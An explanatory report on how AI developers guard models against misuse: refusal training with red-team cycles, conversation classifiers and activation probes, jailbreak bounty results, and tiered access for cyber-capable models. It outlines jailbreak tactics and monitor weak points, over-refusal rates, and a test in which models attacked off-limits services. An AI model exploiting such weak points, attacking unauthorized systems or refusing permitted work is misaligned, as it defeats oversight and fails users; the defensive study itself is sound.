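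OpenAI argues that a strict choice between answering and refusing works especially badly in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may help an attacker, and where users can hide their intentions. When training GPT-5, the company rewarded the model for giving as much help as it safely could, instead of training it to classify the user's intent. OpenAI says this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training. Some of its evidence compares GPT-5 with o3, an older model that differed in other ways, but the company found the same pattern in controlled experiments.

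Filtering can also affect how well a model learns to refuse requests. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blanks in place of medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suspect that their token-filtered model had learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. That would be enough to refuse all medical questions, but the filtered models were worse at distinguishing one medical specialty from another, so a developer might struggle to set different rules for each.

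### The break-fix cycle

The first round of refusal training always leaves gaps. Developers look for them and retrain in a repeating cycle:

1. The red team attacks a candidate version of the model.
2. Staff group the successful attacks by the weakness they exploit.
3. They write or generate new training examples for each group, along with similar-looking requests that the model should answer.
4. They retrain the model.
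5. They test it for harmful answers, over-refusal and general quality, then send the best candidate back to the red team.

Grouping the failures helps the new training cover variations as well as the exact attacks in a report.

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company used this cycle on its Phi-3 models. The training team combined public safety datasets with new examples based on the red team's findings. It used some of this data as replies for the models to imitate and some as pairs of better and worse replies. In each round, the team trained several candidate models on different mixtures of data and sent a shortlist to the red team, which worked independently. After several rounds, the models gave 75 percent fewer harmful responses on average.

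This is a large improvement, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is. Microsoft compared the finished models with versions that had received no safety training, using prompts from the same red team whose findings had shaped the new training data. The result shows that the cycle repaired known kinds of failure, but it is weaker evidence about attacks the team hadn't thought of. When Microsoft later tested one of the Phi-3.5 models in four languages, a role-playing strategy spread over several messages still produced violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four.

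The models also refused many harmless requests. Microsoft measured this with XSTest, a public test with 200 requests that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
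| Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 4.0% | 0.8% |

XSTest's harmless requests are designed to expose excessive caution, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than the test produces. Microsoft concludes that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The table broadly supports this, but Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful requests than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many harmless ones. Better training can evidently reduce the number of harmless requests a cautious model refuses, even if it doesn't eliminate these refusals.

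Microsoft AI ran a larger version of the cycle for MAI-Thinking-1. In 15 rounds of testing, red teamers tried more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting five to ten turns. Six patterns accounted for most of the successful attacks, including slow escalation from an innocent start, fictional settings and false claims of professional credentials. The same patterns recurred across testers and model versions, so the developers treated them as the real weaknesses and used them as a checklist for collecting new training data. Other red teams found that the model sometimes gave harmful answers in languages such as Yoruba, Telugu and Khmer to requests it reliably refused in English. The developers translated successful English attacks into the affected languages and added them to the training data, which closed much of the gap.

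The success rate of attacks fell by about 44 percent for jailbreaks, 30 percent for child safety and 20 percent for mental health, and by about 22 percent across all the priority categories. These are relative reductions, and the report doesn't give the rates before or after. On the company's own tests, the final model balanced safety and over-refusal better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories of harm.

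Automated versions of the cycle can produce larger measured improvements. *ARES* (2026), a method that repairs both a model and the reward model used to train it, cut the share of attacks that exposed a weakness from 63.5 to 4.3 percent. The researchers advise against trying to eliminate the rest. Many of the remaining failures were ambiguous cases in which people could reasonably disagree about whether an answer was harmful, and training them away would typically cause a sharp rise in over-refusal. A different attacker might also find weaknesses that the method's own search missed.

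### Why refusal training is not enough

Even after all the fixes to MAI-Thinking-1, simple jailbreaks succeeded 4.4 percent of the time, and more elaborate ones, which often adapted to the model's replies, succeeded 26.8 percent of the time.

Fine-tuning is a more serious problem because it can remove a model's refusals altogether. As noted earlier, a few dozen harmful examples may be enough. Customers can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they train the model on their own harmless business documents. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can partly protect against both by screening customers, using classifiers to look for harmful training data and, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, testing the model's safety before and after the change. Testing is the most useful of these against accidents because nothing in the training data would look suspicious.

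These checks don't cover open-weight models, because anyone with modest skill and equipment can fine-tune a copy in private. A developer planning an open-weight release should assume that some users will have a version that never refuses, and judge the risk by what that version can do. Refusal training still protects people who use the model as supplied, and it stops casual misuse.

Filtering out harmful data gives an open-weight developer more lasting protection, but outsiders can rarely tell how much filtering a company has done. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what and how much they removed or how they checked the result.

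Microsoft argued that releasing Phi-3 added no meaningful risk because larger models and other public information were already available. This argument did not depend on Phi-3 continuing to refuse harmful requests. It was reasonable for a model small enough to run on a phone, but a developer could not use it for an open-weight model more capable than anything already public.

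## Classifiers that screen conversations while the model is in use

Some jailbreaks still work after refusal training, so developers that run a model on their own servers also use classifiers to check conversations as they happen. The system acts when a classifier's score for a request or an answer passes a threshold the developer sets. A lower threshold catches more misuse but interrupts more legitimate work. Almost everyone who uses a popular model is harmless, so false alarms limit how strict a developer can be.

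### Four ways to screen a conversation

The four main kinds of automatic screening differ mostly in cost and in how much of the context they take into account.

| Method | What it reads | Cost | Delay | Main weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Text or code, for set patterns | Very low | Very short | Miss harm that depends on context or uses new wording |
| Prompted model | Text, guided by written instructions | High | Longest | Can miss a request split into harmless-looking steps; cheaper models are less accurate |
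| Trained classifier | Text | Moderate | Moderate | Takes time to build; may miss harms unlike its training examples |
| Linear probe | The main model's internal activity | Almost none | Minimal | Usually needs retraining for each new model; can fail on unfamiliar material |

Some screening tools are ordinary software that applies fixed rules. Meta's CodeShield, for example, searches model-written code for known insecure patterns, such as weak encryption. The same code always gets the same result, which makes the tool easy to check. But fixed rules can't establish whether a user who wants to break into a server owns it.

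A prompted model is easy to set up because the developer only has to write instructions for an ordinary language model. The instructions can be as simple as a yes-or-no question about whether a text is harmful, and the developer can change the policy by rewriting them. But a second language model has to process every exchange. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first.

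A trained classifier is a language model that the developer has fine-tuned on labeled examples of harmful and harmless text. It can be much smaller than the model it guards because it performs only one task. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and versions of Google's ShieldGemma have between 2 billion and 27 billion.

A linear probe needs the least extra computation because it reuses numbers that the main model has already produced. For the same reason, it works only with that model. A company that buys access to another developer's model and receives only text can't use a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

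### What follows a flag

If the request scores too high, the system can block it before the model starts to answer. Sometimes the harm becomes clear only in the answer, so the system may also score the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway through. It can also alter the answer, end the session or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Developers usually take stronger action when the risk is more severe, and in extreme cases they may contact the police.

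In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorized employees assess flagged content when the automatic classifier's confidence is too low or the context is complicated, so they may read what users thought was private.

A system can stop an answer partway through only if the probe's score arrives in time. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a probe in two ways. An inline probe can end the response before the model produces its next token, but the model may have to wait for it. A probe that runs alongside the model adds no delay, but the user may see some harmful text before the probe flags it. If an inline probe takes too long, the developer has to choose between letting the answer continue unchecked and interrupting the user because of a technical fault.

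Screening a model's output as it is generated can add only a small delay. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Beam, a large model from their employer, Reflection AI. Their system held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 people using the model at once and the probe running on the same chips as the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and total output fell by 4.8 percent. Moving the probe to its own chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6 percent, but required a fifth chip for a model that otherwise ran on four.

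A classifier also has to stop flagging a conversation once the content is no longer harmful. Blocking a model's refusal of a harmful request, for example, achieves nothing. Alfano and colleagues therefore labeled each request, action or explanation within a conversation separately. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on these labels scored about 0.90 at picking out harmful requests with few false alarms. Probes trained on one label per conversation scored about 0.64, although they were slightly better at detecting that a conversation contained harm somewhere.

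### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic has published one of the most detailed accounts of such a system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a list of rules, called a constitution, that says which kinds of content the model may produce. The rules might permit recipes for mustard, for instance, and forbid recipes for mustard gas. The company turns the rules into a classifier in three steps:

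1. With Claude's help, it generates a large number of requests and answers for every permitted and forbidden category.
2. It varies these examples, for instance by translating them into other languages or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. It trains the classifiers on the results, adding a set of harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

Generated examples can cover harms that rarely appear in real conversations. They also make updates quick, since Anthropic can change a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

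The first system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Its best-known results come from two versions. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found the universal jailbreak they were looking for, which in this test meant one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

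Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers in place. The lighter version refused an additional 0.38 percent of users' real requests and required 23.7 percent more computing power. These two figures don't apply to the prototype that survived 3,000 hours of attack. The increase in refusals amounted to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant.

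In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

These attackers had some advantages over real ones. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not repair the classifiers during the week. But a real attacker can keep going for longer than seven days.

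### Judging answers together with their questions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has since rebuilt the system. Further red teaming had exposed two weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so that a classifier checking the answer by itself did not flag it.

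The new design replaces the separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the request. It scores the request first, then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it. A harmful request split into pieces often becomes recognizable once the model starts to put them together, and a disguised answer is easier to recognize alongside the instructions for disguising it.

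Disguise has a drawback for the attacker too, because the model performs worse under such instructions. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly in normal use, but only 49 percent under one attack of this kind and 32.3 percent under another. The gap between the two attacks concerned the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

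The exchange classifier took about 50 percent more compute to run than the older pair because a larger model now processed the answers.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce the computing power needed, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, an arrangement called a *cascade*. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10 percent of traffic, to the larger one for a decision. Because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, the developer can set a low threshold for flagging exchanges there and use a weaker model that requires less computation.

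The smaller classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the larger one. If checking one exchange with the larger classifier costs 1 unit, then screening 100 exchanges costs:

- first stage: 100 × 1/3 = 33.3 units
- second stage: 10 × 1 = 10 units
- total: 43.3 units, of which the first stage makes up 77 percent

Cunningham and colleagues report the same share. The classifier that needs less compute per exchange accounts for most of the total compute because it runs on all the traffic, while the other runs on a tenth of it.

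On these figures, a cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than sending all 100 exchanges to the larger classifier. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, but the updated second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The cascade therefore reduced compute by a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the rounded figures imply. The first stage used most of the remaining compute, so the researchers looked for a replacement that needed less.

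### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe turns them into a probability of harm:

probability = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations for the current token, and *w* is the list of weights the probe learned in training, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant, *b*. A positive total suggests harm and a negative one suggests no harm. The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 100 percent, so 0 becomes 50 percent and 2 becomes 88 percent.

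Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an openly available model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to make a mistake, and a single high score could block a harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged the totals over 16 tokens during training. Suppose 15 tokens in a row each have a total of −4 and one has a total of 8. That one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9 percent, but the average of all 16 is −3.25, which gives about 4 percent. If all 16 had a total of 2, the average would also be 2 and the probability 88 percent, so averaging does not hide sustained evidence of harm. When the model is in use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more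 weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

Training was also difficult because each example had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer before it is complete. Two exchanges might share the same harmless opening, with only one later turning harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward estimating a 50 percent chance of harm throughout the opening, since half of these examples are labeled "harmful". The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then treat the opening as harmless without penalty, but was penalized heavily for a confident false alarm. Averaging and weighting each reduced the success rate of attacks, and using both worked best.

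Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the main model. The 2026 probe beat the cascade's smaller classifier on about 7,000 red-team exchanges and nearly matched the larger one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

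Combining the probe with the larger text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, whose scores tended to rise and fall together. This is good evidence for layering safeguards that rely on different information. The researchers chose the best mix using the same data they tested it on, which slightly overstates the benefit, but an equal mix did almost as well.

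In the final system, a probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5 percent of them to a text classifier. The system then combines the two results, giving the probe 55 percent of the weight. Replacing the old first stage removes 77 percent of the cascade's cost, and sending 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage instead of 10 percent cuts the remaining cost nearly in half. Together, these changes leave about 13 percent of the cascade's cost (0.23 × 0.55), in line with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. If the original pair of classifiers still added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model, the final system would add less than 1 percent.

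### What the attackers found

Anthropic tested every version through a bounty program. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one method to get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer was successful if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. A method that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

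The 95 percent ranges in the table are calculated from the published counts with a standard method that assumes each discovery was independent of the others.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95 percent range | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 100 |
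| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 3.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one discovery. If the system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, a result at least this favorable would still occur about 15 percent of the time. One more discovery would have doubled its rate to 10.1 per million, above the rates of both intermediate systems. The counts suggest that greatly reducing the system's computation did not make it much easier to break, but they are too small to show which of the three newer designs is strongest.

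The true uncertainty is probably wider than these ranges, because discoveries are not independent. One skilled person may find several related weaknesses, or give up after the first. Conditions also changed between tests. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and began giving participants sample questions with their grading criteria. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude.

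Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions became rarer. Participants found four against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the cascade. About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system also produced none, and the only high-risk vulnerability found in that system took 30 hours to find.

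According to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The cascade's zero therefore shows only how well it resisted the bounty's participants. The final system's zero also comes from the bounty, so it has the same limitation.

Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software surrounding a classifier could act as jailbreaks, and concluded that developers need to test the system end to end.

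The final system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic in a month-long trial that ended on January 1, 2026. The paper compares this with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, which probably overstates the improvement, because Anthropic's newer implementation of the old design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent.

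### Why most flags can be false alarms

When misuse is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as they do for red-team graders, even if the system flags only 0.05 percent of exchanges. Developers don't know exactly how rare misuse is, so the following figures are an illustration. Suppose users have 10 million exchanges with a model and 100 of them are harmful. The system flags 5,000 exchanges (0.05 percent), including 95 of the harmful ones.

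| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,905 | 9,994,995 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

The system caught 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged about one harmless exchange in 2,000, yet 98 percent of its flags are false alarms. Catching the other five harmful exchanges would hardly change that percentage. For half of the flags to be correct, the system would have to wrongly flag about one-fiftieth as many harmless exchanges.

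The right response to a flag therefore depends on how much harm it would do if the flag were mistaken. Blocking one answer is a minor nuisance for most of the 4,905 innocent users, though a researcher who works on pathogens every day might be blocked repeatedly. Closing an account after a single flag would punish about 52 innocent people for every guilty one. Developers need more evidence before closing an account, and can get some of it by looking at the user's behavior over time.

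Human review has limits as well. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, 5,000 flags would take more than 400 hours. The reviewer would also see about 50 false alarms for every real case, and people who see so few real cases may start to dismiss flags too quickly.

The same arithmetic shows why a cascade is appealing. A first stage that flags 5.5 percent of traffic for a second check would select 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges, at most 100 of them harmful. Blocking all 550,000 would make the product unpleasant to use, but a better classifier could check them again at an affordable cost.

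### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Google takes false alarms into account when it designs its classifiers. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that screen users' requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. When they chose the threshold for flagging a request, they counted a mistaken flag on an ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack. They were more tolerant of mistaken flags on legitimate security questions, which closely resemble attacks and are much less common than ordinary requests.

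Very long requests caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, and a harmful instruction may take up only a few lines among thousands of lines of code. A probe that averages its score over the whole request loses the signal from those lines. Relying on the highest scores instead can cause false alarms, and one probe that did this flagged 82 percent of harmless long requests. Google chose a design that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average.

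| Method | Harmless coding requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | AI-disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written instructions | 0.3% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Google's chosen probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |

The chosen probe handles long requests well even though the researchers trained it only on shorter ones. Training a comparable probe on long requests cost 22 times as much. But the chosen probe missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as the prompted model. It would also be impractical to use alone, since it would wrongly flag 0.7 percent of ordinary requests, or 70,000 out of 10 million.

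Kramár and colleagues at Google also tested a cascade, but it divides the work differently from Anthropic's. The system clears requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. With about 8 percent of requests going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Based on this work, Google has put probes into its public products. The researchers concede that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defense.

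### OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 system used a cascade in which a fast classifier identified exchanges about biology and sent only those to a more computationally intensive check. This should catch a dangerous biology question even if it contains no sign of a jailbreak. But it also sends many ordinary biology exchanges to the second stage, and the classifier might miss a request disguised so well that it doesn't look like biology.

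More recently, OpenAI has adopted probes. Alfano and colleagues compare several designs, including an OpenAI probe from November 2026 that, unlike a simple linear probe, combines evidence from different parts of a conversation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with successive layers of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, automated investigators, and human staff. The system mainly monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehavior, but it also uses little compute to check everything and investigates a small part in detail. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's activation classifiers inspect every token a model produces.

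Meta publishes its screening tools for others to use. Besides Llama Guard and CodeShield, it has released Llama Firewall, which combines several detection methods to protect AI agents. One of Meta's tools, AlignmentCheck, examines a model's written reasoning for signs that a prompt injection has diverted it from the user's request. These tools help companies that build products on open-weight models, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it can leave them out.

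By late 2026, Reflection AI had a probe for Beam that carried information forward from earlier in the conversation, so it could interpret a command in light of what the user had said before. With thresholds chosen to flag at most 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model working from written instructions, caught 72.7 percent.

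Much of the probe's lead came from locating the harm within a conversation. When the researchers counted only whether each harmful conversation triggered any alarm, the probe caught 94.1 percent and Kimi K3 caught 92.6 percent. The probe had also been trained on more than a million labeled passages, while Kimi K3 had no special training. Language models did better than the probe on isolated requests when the researchers allowed few false alarms. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56 percent and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03 percent, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions and the probe had to score them token by token.

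Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent from Gray Swan, a security company, had used successfully against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27 percent of all the agent's attempts succeeded. With it, 0.56 percent succeeded undetected. The agent had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay shows little about attackers who can learn from its alarms. Even without that feedback, at least one attack succeeded undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors tested, down from 77 without the probe.

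## Controls on who can use which capabilities

A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask the same question about how a pathogen infects people, and a security tester hired to break into a company's network needs much the same help as a thief. Refusal training and classifiers work mainly from the text of a conversation, which seldom shows who the user is, and a dishonest user can claim any profession. A developer that knows nothing else about its users has to help both the legitimate user and the attacker or refuse both. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work", which includes a good deal of legitimate work.

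Access controls let a developer consider who is making a request as well as its content. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who use a version of a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens than the public version has.

### How each control works and fails

An identity check ties an account to a real person or organization. It deters people who need to stay anonymous and makes it harder to open many accounts or return after a ban. But it doesn't reveal what anyone intends, and a criminal can steal or buy a verified account. Developers can require a hardware security key, a small device the user needs to log in. This stops a thief who has only the password, but it doesn't stop an account holder from selling the key along with the account.

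In a tiered access system, the developer sets stricter requirements for access to more capabilities. OpenAI's April 2026 policy plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, bases the tier on the applicant's identity, intended use and security, and on how many people the work would protect. Most stolen accounts will then give access only to the lower tiers. However, the top tier becomes a more attractive target, and a dishonest employee of an approved company can misuse it without stealing an account.

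Developers can also review how applicants plan to use a capability. Applicants describe their work and may have to sign a legal statement that they have permission to test the systems involved. This review excludes people with no plausible reason for access and gives the developer grounds to act if an account's activity doesn't match its application. Someone can still gain access by lying convincingly, and an honest tester may later take on work that nobody reviewed.

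Rate limits cap how much one account can do in a given time. They slow large-scale misuse, such as mass fraud, and reduce the number of jailbreaks a person can try, but they do little when one answer is enough to cause harm. A person can also get around them by using many accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and each account gets 100 attempts a month. If attempts are independent, one account has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, while 20 accounts together have about an 86 percent chance. Rate limits therefore depend on identity checks to keep one person from opening many accounts.

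Other limits apply to the model itself. Developers can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no network access, or require a person to approve each piece of code before it runs. Developers can also limit how long an agent works unsupervised. These measures prevent accidents and make it harder to automate an attack, but a user who obtains harmful code can still run it elsewhere.

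A staged release lets the developer correct problems while only a small group is using the model. The early stages expose technical faults and false alarms better than they expose misuse, because misuse is rare. If one user in 100,000 intends serious harm, a randomly chosen group of 200 has about a 0.2 percent chance of including such a person. Developers also choose their first users for trustworthiness, which lowers the chance further.

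Since each control can fail, developers usually also monitor approved users, for example for logins from unexpected countries. The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for customers who handle classified or sensitive information, because detailed monitoring may be inappropriate for them. The developer then has to rely more on its initial checks.

### OpenAI's program for vetted defenders

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced a model less likely to refuse security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do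 toward verifying who uses them.

In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares both tiers with ordinary access on a test of advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack.

| Access | Who qualifies | Model | Safeguards relaxed | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
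| Ordinary | General users | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organizations doing defensive work | GPT-5.6 Sol | Filters on security requests | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Approved people and organizations doing advanced research or testing attacks | GPT-5.6-Cyber | The model's own refusals, through further training | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because the model itself still refused nearly every request. The test doesn't measure the work Blue is meant to support, such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in, where the filters probably matter more. An earlier specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3 percent of the advanced requests, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

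In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for software that bypasses a Mac's password protections and decrypts a browser's stored cookies, while the older specialized model and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. In May, OpenAI had said it would keep blocking credential theft and attacks on unauthorized systems even for vetted users, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. Either a security tester or a thief could have written the Mac request, so telling them apart now depends largely on what OpenAI knows about the customer.

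OpenAI compensates for the weaker refusals with identity checks, legal statements, restrictions on approved uses and monitoring. Since September 1, it has required individual members to use hardware security keys. It also encourages customers of Codex, its coding agent, to turn on an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they run and can block destructive ones. OpenAI's April plan also describes a slower check, in which staff compare suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers to find compromised accounts. If the risk rises, the company can reduce an account's quota, require a new login, move the user to a lower tier or remove access.

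#### GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026, is a version of Astra trained for authorized security research. OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity, whereas it rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. It first gave access to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. By default, requests through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved networks, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (2026). This restriction makes a stolen login less useful unless the intruder is already inside the customer's network. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added identity and account security requirements, and that the model checks in with the company more often when a user makes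 a high-risk request.

OpenAI also trained the model to attack only the targets a researcher has authorized. To test this, it gave the model a difficult task alongside easily compromised services that were off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits service in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when it included the instructions. This is good evidence that an honest customer's test is less likely to spread to someone else's computers. It doesn't address misuse by a customer who falsely lists a victim's system as an authorized target.

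The gains for defenders look substantial. OpenAI says researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber* (Shao, 2026) reports that 588 of the Linux flaws were new. Irregular, the outside testing company, found a smaller advance, with GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra except on long multistep tasks, where it did better. These results don't measure how well the program keeps attackers out. Assessing that would require figures such as how many approved accounts OpenAI had to suspend and how long it took to notice them.

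### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, to selected technology and security companies, which received a preview through Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. When Anthropic later expanded the project, it said a general release would require safeguards that it had not built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had built either. The difficulty was blocking harmful uses reliably without also blocking helpful ones.

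According to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026), Glasswing had roughly 200 partners by early summer, and they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its product for finding and repairing flaws, and announced that the model would soon be in partners' security tools (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A developer can use a product like this to give customers a model's findings without giving them unrestricted use of the model.

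On October 6, Anthropic replaced the separate arrangements with one program that security teams can apply to join. Its three tiers are Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*). All three include Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's other leading models, with fewer classifiers blocking security work. Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. By then Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*), but Anthropic (2026) conceded two days later that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

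### The dispute over restricted access

The main argument for restricting access is that defenders need a head start. Anthropic estimated that models with Mythos-level abilities could become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Attackers can't later use the flaws that defenders repair in that time. But the benefit depends on repairing flaws, which is now harder than finding them. Defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term as attackers use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them, according to a joint report by three security organizations cited by CyberScoop.

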